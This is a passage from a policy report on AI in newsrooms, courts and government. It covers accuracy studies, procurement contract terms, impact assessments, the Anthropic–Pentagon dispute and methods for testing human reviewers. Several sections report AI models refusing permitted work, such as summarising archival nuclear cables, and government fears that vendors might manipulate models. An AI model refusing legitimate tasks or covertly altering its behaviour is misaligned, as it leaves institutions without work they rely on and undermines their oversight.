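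Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was the worst area, with serious faults such as missing or misleading attribution in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems affected 20%, and an answer could have both kinds of problem. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after he had died.

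The broadcasters tested the free consumer versions available in late May and early June 2025, when ChatGPT normally ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The companies have since replaced these models, so the percentages describe the assistants as they were then. The broadcasters have a stake in the subject, because assistants compete with them for audiences and use their work, but anyone can check whether a quotation appears in the article cited as its source.

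A newsroom cannot infer the error rate of its own summary tool from this study. An assistant answering a reader's question has to find, choose and combine sources. A summary tool works from one article that an editor has already checked, and another editor can compare the summary with it in a minute. Missing attribution, the most common fault in the study, is rarely a problem when the summary appears directly above its source article. Either kind of tool could drop context or present an opinion as a fact, so a newsroom should test for those faults.

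The method is more useful to a newsroom than the score. The broadcasters asked people who knew each subject to judge answers in their own languages against fixed criteria. A broadcaster could test a vendor's tool the same way before buying it and after every update, using its own articles and including the languages it publishes in least.

### Who controls the technology underneath

A broadcaster can still depend on its supplier when an AI tool's output is accurate. IBC reported that in June 2025 the EBU's Technical Assembly called for "sovereign, interoperable, resilient, and sustainable" cloud and AI infrastructure for public media. "Sovereign" means under European control and European law. Members wanted better security, certainty about which authorities had jurisdiction, and less exposure to geopolitical risk. Several were already planning their own data centres to supplement commercial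 cloud services.

A broadcaster that runs its archive, editing systems and AI tools on one foreign company's cloud risks more than the vendor reading its files, which was the concern in the FCA's case. A dispute or a government order could interrupt its output, possibly while it is covering that same government. Even without a threat, managers who know they could not leave the supplier may hesitate to offend it.

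A week after the call for sovereignty, the EBU announced a partnership with Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips. The EBU seeks to use the partnership to reduce its members' dependence on a few other American companies. They plan to develop language models trained on local data, tools for recommending programmes, and cloud systems that combine broadcasters' own equipment with outside services. IBC lists Nvidia's commercial software platform and staff training among the company's contributions.

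The EBU's partnership with Nvidia is defensible partly because a broadcaster that owns its chips can keep using them if it falls out with the supplier, whereas a cloud company can cut off a service overnight. The EBU is also contributing its own designs for connecting media systems, and it wants the work to follow open-source principles so that members can replace individual parts. But members may come to rely on Nvidia's software as well as its chips, and engineers whom Nvidia has trained will find its products the easiest to use. MPs raised a similar concern about Palantir's growing role across the British government. Running the same newsroom tool on a competitor's hardware while the project is still small would be a fair test of whether members could switch.

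Matt Brittin, who became the BBC's director-general in 2026 after a long career at Google, told the Culture, Media and Sport Committee in July that it was unlikely to be sustainable for the BBC to build all its own technology. A week later he told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that Britain had no large language model of its own, according to the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), which witnesses and members had not yet had the chance to correct. Samir Shah, the BBC's chairman, warned at the same session that a shrinking BBC would leave American or Chinese owners in control of Britain's access to video.

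Brittin knows the big suppliers well, which should help the BBC bargain with them. He also spent years at Google, which sells AI models, so the BBC would do well to let others lead any choice between Google and its competitors.

Money limits the choice between building and buying too. In November the National Audit Office warned that further savings could reduce the BBC's data and cyber capability and delay the replacement of ageing technology (Priestley, 2026, *Report warns of risks to BBC's tech infrastructure from proposed savings*). Staff with the skills to run an in-house model can also judge whether a vendor's model is good. If the BBC loses them, it will have to buy more and will be less able to check what it buys.

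### Is editorial responsibility enough?

Some people think broadcasters need no special rules for AI because somebody already answers for every item they publish. EU law partly reflects this view. From August 2026, the AI Act requires organisations to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, but it exempts text that has had human review or editorial control if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The exemption does not cover fake video.

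There are good arguments for leaving control of AI tools to broadcasters' own editors. ZDF's journalists broke existing rules, and the same editors would have had to apply any new one. A regulator that inspected newsroom software could also end up influencing the news, which charters and media laws try to prevent. Fletcher told the Reuters Institute that thousands of BBC staff make editorial decisions every day, mostly without help and mostly well. He wants staff to make decisions about AI the same way, with a central team to help anyone who is unsure.

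Relying on editors to check AI output assumes they have the time and inclination to do it. Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible for AI at Finland's public broadcaster YLE, said overseeing AI fell to middle managers who already had too much to do. Scroll, an Indian news site, has limited how much AI-assisted work its staff may be asked to review, because close checking was tiring them out. In three studies with 1,372 participants, researchers at the Wharton business school found that people adopted AI answers even when these were deliberately wrong, and still grew more confident.

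Some faults are also impossible to spot by checking one story at a time, however careful the editor. In Fletcher's example, a translated story that uses "he" for a doctor looks normal, but a review of 10,000 stories can reveal that the software turns nearly every doctor into a man. No editor has approved anything wrong, but the broadcaster has still failed part of its audience. Broadcasters therefore need someone to count such patterns across all their stories, as well as an editor responsible for each one. The BBC's evaluation team is well placed to do the counting if it publishes what it finds.

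### What the next Charter might say

The current Charter expires on 31 December 2027. The government's Green Paper lists changing viewing habits, weak representation of some audiences, falling trust, struggling local media and shortage of money as reasons for change, but not AI in the newsroom. It does mention that officials may use AI to find themes in responses to the public consultation, with no automated decisions.

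Parliament has paid more attention to technology. In October the Commons committee that had questioned Brittin, now called the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, published its *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026). The review recommended giving the BBC new public purposes on innovation and technology and on combating misinformation, and ending political appointments to its board. The government had promised a white paper during 2026 but had not finalised its proposals when the MPs reported.

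A purpose on technology could support the BBC's work on its own models, or it could just oblige the BBC to use more AI. Which of these happens depends largely on funding. In September the Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned that the government must pay for any new duties, including any on technological innovation, or accept that the BBC will do less elsewhere (*Time for a “bold, confident and unapologetic” approach*, 2026). The BBC's income from the licence fee has fallen by more than 30% in real terms over a decade, and it was already planning to cut its costs by a tenth. If it were given a duty to innovate but no money for engineers, it would probably meet that duty by buying more from the large American suppliers.

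## Contract terms, impact assessments and audits

Public institutions have the most influence over a supplier before they sign, because they can still refuse to buy. After that, they depend on the contract and on whether their own staff notice mistakes. Governments have written rules for each stage, but many institutions follow them late or only in part, and no rule covers every institution.

### The American deadline

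In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the US president's budget office, sent federal agencies one memorandum on using AI and another on buying it. In the first, OMB told agencies to adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect people, such as those that help decide who gets a benefit. Agencies must test such a system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor it for harm, train its users, keep a person in charge and give those affected a way to appeal. They had until 3 April 2026 to do this, obtain a waiver or stop using the system.

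FedScoop then asked 28 agencies whether they had complied. NASA and the departments of Labor, State and Veterans Affairs had, but some agencies were still working on the requirements and a few seemed to have missed the deadline. Others had reclassified their systems, so the rules no longer applied.

Reclassifying is sometimes correct, because an agency may have labelled a harmless tool too cautiously. But it is also the easiest way to avoid the safeguards. An agency could describe software that recommends refusing permits as a tool for summarising applications, and the safeguards would no longer apply even though officers used it as before. Agencies apply the label themselves, and before the deadline FedScoop found that they differed in how they did so and in how closely they followed the safeguards. The agency that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, DC, mentioned pressure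 on its funding and staffing.

The second memorandum tells agencies to stop vendors from training models on non-public government data without consent, and to avoid vendor lock-in by insisting on portable data and clear prices. Negotiating these terms takes practice. Federal use of AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, but agencies do not systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases, according to a Government Accountability Office (GAO) study described in Lyskawa (2026), *GAO Says Agencies Should Reflect On AI Procurements*. In a separate report, GAO found that OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy problems that experts had identified in government use of AI.

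Neither memorandum binds the courts, so a federal judge's chambers could buy a drafting tool without any of this.

### Canada's impact score

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to most federal departments when they use software to make or support decisions about people. Before launching a system, the department must fill in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. Each answer earns points for risk, for example if the decision is hard to reverse or the system uses personal information. The total, as a percentage of the maximum, gives one of four levels:

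| Level | Score | Can the system decide without a person? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Yes |
| II | 26–50% | Yes |
| III | 51–75% | No, a person must make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | No, a person must make the final decision |

Higher levels also require more expert review and fuller explanations. Departments score their safeguards separately, and a department that earns at least 80% of the available points gets a 15% reduction in its risk score. If a system scores 55%, a person must make the final decision. With enough points for consultation, data checks and documentation, the score would fall below 50% and the department could automate the decision completely. The reduction rewards careful preparation, but the system's mistakes would hurt people just as much as before, and nobody would have to look at each case.

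By 2025 departments had published only a few dozen assessments, whereas the government's first AI register, released that November, listed about 400 systems. Many of those systems do not make decisions about anyone, so the gap does not prove that departments broke the rule. But departments decide whether the directive covers a system, much as American agencies decide what is high-impact. This is also why it matters that the immigration department described Chinook, its spreadsheet tool, as making no recommendations.

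### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act classes some systems as high-risk, including those that help decide benefit claims and those that help judges research facts and law. Before using one, a public body must assess its effect on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe who could be harmed and how, who will oversee the system, and what the body will do if something goes wrong. The body must send the results to a regulator and register its use of the system. It must also assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

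In 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Many systems already in public use have until August 2030. There is no compliance to measure yet, but Dutch audits give an idea of the work ahead. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that central government bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the 433 AI systems they reported, and had entered only 5% in the public register. In 2022 it examined nine government algorithms in detail, and only three met all its basic requirements.

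### Britain's transparency records

The UK relies more on public disclosure. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, departments publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. They name the supplier and explain what the tool does, what data it uses and how staff review its output. The Cabinet Office's record of its file-deletion software is useful because it discloses the method, the error rate and the number of files destroyed.

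The UK government made the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024. Almost a year later, the Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records. More have appeared since, but no statute requires them, and a person whose case went through an unregistered tool may never find out that the tool exists. Departments write their own records, and readers cannot check whether staff review the output as described.

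### Seven terms worth having

An assessment describes what the buyer expects to happen, while the contract determines what it can do if something else happens. These seven terms would cover most of the problems in the earlier cases. The wording is plain English, which a lawyer would need to tighten:

| Term | In plain words | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Data use | The supplier uses our data only for this job, and never to train or improve a model for anyone else. | People and firms named in the files |
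| Sub-processors | The supplier lists every company that handles our data and gets our written approval before adding one. | Control over who sees the data |
| Model changes | The supplier gives us 30 days' notice of any change to the model and lets us test the new version first. | Consistent decisions |
| Logs | The supplier saves each input, output and model version for as long as someone can challenge the decision, and gives us copies. | The institution's ability to explain itself |
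| Audit rights | We, or anyone we appoint, can test the live system and inspect its records. | The chance to find errors early |
| Disclosure to courts | The supplier gives a court or tribunal whatever it needs to decide a challenge, in confidence if necessary. | The person affected |
| Exit | The supplier returns our data, logs and settings in a format other products can read, then deletes its copies and proves it. | The freedom to leave |

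The term on sub-processors might have prevented a year of argument about whether Courtsdesk, the court-reporting database, could hire an AI company. The period for keeping logs should be based on the time limits for challenging a decision. The EU's minimum of six months would be too short for a scheme like Robodebt, in which the Australian government asked people to explain income from five years earlier.

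Vendors resist disclosure to courts because they fear losing trade secrets, but this secrecy can leave the buyer with a product it cannot safely use for its intended purpose. Houston's school district used a private company's software to score teachers on their pupils' test results, and planned to dismiss those with low scores. The company kept its formula secret, so teachers could not check whether their scores were right. In 2017 a federal judge accepted that the vendor might be entitled to its secrets, but allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. The district settled.

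Canada's directive makes some of these terms compulsory. Departments must keep the right to access and test commercial systems, including for an audit or a court case, and to let outsiders review them where necessary.

### What the US government now puts in its contracts

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole US government, has written its own clause for contracts involving large language models, effective 19 October 2026. The clause covers some of the seven terms and is a fair guide to what a very large customer can get.

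*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that a vendor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a change that materially worsens a model's bias, safeguards, performance or truthfulness. The government can run its own automated tests and stop using the model at any time. If it ends a contract because of the vendor's failings, the vendor is liable for the cost of decommissioning the system only up to 25% of the order. The law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, adds that a vendor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, and that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service.

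The contract term on notice of model changes is the weakest one for an agency that decides individual cases. Suppose an update makes a model slightly stricter about what counts as proof of address. Its average accuracy stays the same, so the vendor may not consider the change material, but some applicants who would have succeeded before the update now fail. Even if the vendor reports the change, an office that handles 500 applications a day could process 2,500 with the new version if the notice arrives five days later. Advance notice would let the agency run old applications through both versions and compare the results.

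GSA's June draft prohibited training on government data and protected vendors from having to disclose source code, model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). That is a reasonable compromise as long as the agency can test the model and keep its logs.

### Buyers without leverage

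Most institutions are far smaller than the US government. The National Center for State Courts' guide *AI Readiness for the State Courts* (2025) advises courts to set up a committee to approve AI projects and monitor them afterwards. It suggests including court managers, technical experts, legal staff and clerks, along with outside ethicists and community representatives. The guide also covers how to choose between building and buying a system, and how to deal with vendors.

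One of its examples is the Superior Court in Orange County, California, which has about 1,500 employees and a Data Council that oversees AI. A rural court with two judges and three clerks cannot form such a committee or negotiate with a company like Microsoft. Arizona offers a more realistic model for small courts. Its statewide code governs generative AI in every state court and requires people to review everything AI generates. It also sorts tools by what courts may use them for, so a clerk in a small town can look up whether a tool is approved without evaluating it.

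Public bodies need skills as well as money to audit a vendor. When Britain's National Audit Office surveyed government bodies in 2023, 70% described a lack of skills as a barrier to using AI. A body without technical staff may sign a contract with an excellent audit right and have nobody who knows how to use it. HMRC had a milder version of this problem with Concentrix, because it had the data but had cut the team that managed the contract.

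Shared templates help with drafting. The GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José started in 2023, publishes a standard vendor agreement and an "AI FactSheet" on which vendors describe their systems. Hundreds of state and local agencies belong to it. A form that hundreds of customers use is harder for a vendor to ignore than one small town's questionnaire. Vendors don't have to accept the template's terms, however, and a town that needs a particular product may still have to sign the vendor's own contract.

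A vendor may be unable to agree to a contract term even if it wants to. Baker Botts, a law firm, described a 200-person company selling document analysis to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under GSA's first draft clause, that company would have had to vouch for the AI firm whose model it used, although it had accepted that firm's non-negotiable terms with a click. The agency's rights would then have depended on the small company's influence over the AI firm. GSA's final version calls for the main contractor to use "best efforts" in vetting its subcontractors, which is fairer to the small company but gives the agency less certainty.

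Cheap introductory offers can also weaken a buyer's position. GSA's first agreement with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave agencies access for $1 per user. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that GSA replaced it in October 2026 with a 40% discount on usage-based charges. The article notes that agencies had become dependent on promotional prices and that usage-based charges make costs difficult to predict. An agency that has built its daily work around a $1 tool has to renegotiate when stopping would be disruptive, so it should agree on the later price before it starts.

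### When the vendor sets limits on use

Vendors also have policies that restrict what customers may use their models for. A dispute over two such restrictions led the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to ban Anthropic's products in 2026.

Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the appeal ruling. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. After the company refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth formally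 declared Claude a risk to the department's supply chain. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

The government argues that Congress and the courts set the limits on military force and surveillance, and that a supplier should not add its own. Its lawyers also argued that the company might manipulate its models to undermine the military's use of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A model that refused an instruction during an operation could also put soldiers in danger.

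Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It also argued that the government was punishing it for its views. The department could have used the ordinary procurement process to let the contract end and buy from another vendor. Instead it relied on a seldom-used law on supply chain security, as Notice & Comment pointed out.

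Courts have split over the government's actions against the company. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated. She struck down one of two designations against the company, the government-wide ban, and the ban on contractors dealing with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the evidence supporting the government's actions as "slim".

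On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the other designation, which was made under a different statute. The majority thought the department's fear that models would shut down unexpectedly was reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. For now the Pentagon can exclude Claude, and civilian agencies can buy it at a discount.

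Each side has a point that matters to institutions with no interest in weapons. A public body should know a vendor's limits before it starts work. An archive reviewing old cables about nuclear tests, for example, might find that a model refuses to summarise them because its maker restricts answers about nuclear weapons. The archive should test the model on difficult examples before buying, get any restrictions in writing and have a second tool or trained staff ready. But a restriction that the buyer and vendor agreed to openly is much less dangerous than a hidden one, because the buyer can plan around it or choose another supplier. If the government can punish a vendor severely for insisting on a restriction, vendors may stop stating their limits, and customers would lose warnings about what a product cannot safely do.

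### The clause on lawful use

GSA wrote its first draft clause during the same dispute and published it on 6 March. The clause would have given the government a licence to use a vendor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and overridden the vendor's policies. This would have extended the Pentagon's demand to civilian purchasing.

After companies objected, GSA removed the lawful-purpose licence from its June draft, which instead limited the government to the uses described in each contract. This suits statutory duties better than either extreme, because the agency has to decide what it needs the tool for and the vendor knows what it has agreed to. An unlimited licence might encourage an agency to reuse a tool for a purpose it had never assessed, such as using a search assistant to rank people for investigation.

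The final clause still lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content", although GSA dropped most references to the administration's "unbiased AI principles". *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the clause was much improved but left officials some room to coerce vendors. Here the threat to independence comes from the customer. If one administration presses a vendor to adjust a model's account of history, the same model may be writing summaries for a court or an archive that is supposed to be independent of that administration.

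### Why a person approves the wrong answer

Nearly all these rules ultimately rely on a person to check the output. In a 2022 study, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them.

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors who had been trained on AI to diagnose six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted mistakes in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73% on average, while those who received correct advice scored about 85%. The trial was small and did not involve real patients, but it suggests that training alone will not protect a permit officer from confidently worded mistakes in AI advice.

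People who use AI may also lose the skill they need to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before the clinics adopted it and in 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or workload may have contributed to the drop. If the effect is real, the experts an institution keeps as a safeguard could become less skilled each year.

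A third problem is that reviewers seldom encounter a mistake. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Better software therefore makes its remaining mistakes harder to catch, because an officer who has seen 300 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

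The evidence on whether officials defer to software is mixed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran experiments in the Netherlands, some of them with civil servants, and found no general tendency to trust an algorithm more than a human expert. They did find signs that people followed its advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority. Officials may therefore question software least in the cases where it is most likely to be unfair.

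### Testing the reviewers

An institution can measure whether its human check works, but the rate at which reviewers agree with the software is not enough on its own. If an office's reviewers accept the software's recommendation on 99% of applications, the software may be excellent, or the reviewers may not be reading the files.

A blind sample helps separate the two explanations. The office gives reviewers 200 files without the software's recommendation, then compares their decisions with the software's. If the decisions match on 184 files, or 92%, seeing the recommendation probably accounts for most of the seven-point difference. A senior colleague who does not know which decision came from the software then judges the 16 disputed files. If the software was right on 15 of them, the reviewers were sensible to follow it. If it was right on four, they had been approving mistakes they could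 catch without seeing its recommendation.

Seeded errors measure the check more directly. The office adds files whose correct outcome it already knows, each with a deliberately wrong recommendation, and counts how many the reviewers correct. Airports do something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. Suppose the reviewers correct 24 of 60 seeded errors, a catch rate of 40%. The number of mistakes that get through is then:

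mistakes that get through = applications × software's error rate × (1 − catch rate)

With 10,000 applications and an error rate of 5%, the software makes 500 mistakes, and about 300 of them reach the public with a person's approval. Because the test uses only 60 files, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 53%, which means between about 235 and 355 mistakes would reach the public. Managers could conclude even from the lower number that sign-off is not enough. At ten minutes a file, the test takes ten hours of reviewers' time.

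For the test to be realistic, reviewers should know that seeded files exist but not which ones they are. The office must remove those files before a decision goes out to a real person. Someone has to invent the errors, so the test can miss kinds of mistakes that nobody thought of. The blind sample can find those because it does not depend on guessing them. Seeding also exposes reviewers to errors more often, which may keep them alert.

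The institution should run these tests itself, because a vendor benefits from a high catch rate. In Medicare's pilot, the vendors also employ the reviewers. Medicare could submit test requests that meet its coverage rules and count how many are refused. Adding the result to the pilot's quality scores would have little effect, though, because those scores change a company's pay by at most a tenth.

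If reviewers miss too much, managers can reduce their caseload or have them record their own view before they see the recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that similar interruptions reduced over-reliance on AI, but that participants liked them less. Staff with a backlog will probably dislike the interruptions too, and the office will get through fewer files. The business case for the software usually counts the hours saved by faster approvals, so it should also account for these slower reviews.

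Neither OMB's safeguards nor Britain's transparency standard requires this kind of test. British departments already have to describe in their public records how people review a tool's output, and they could add the catch rate and the date of the last test.
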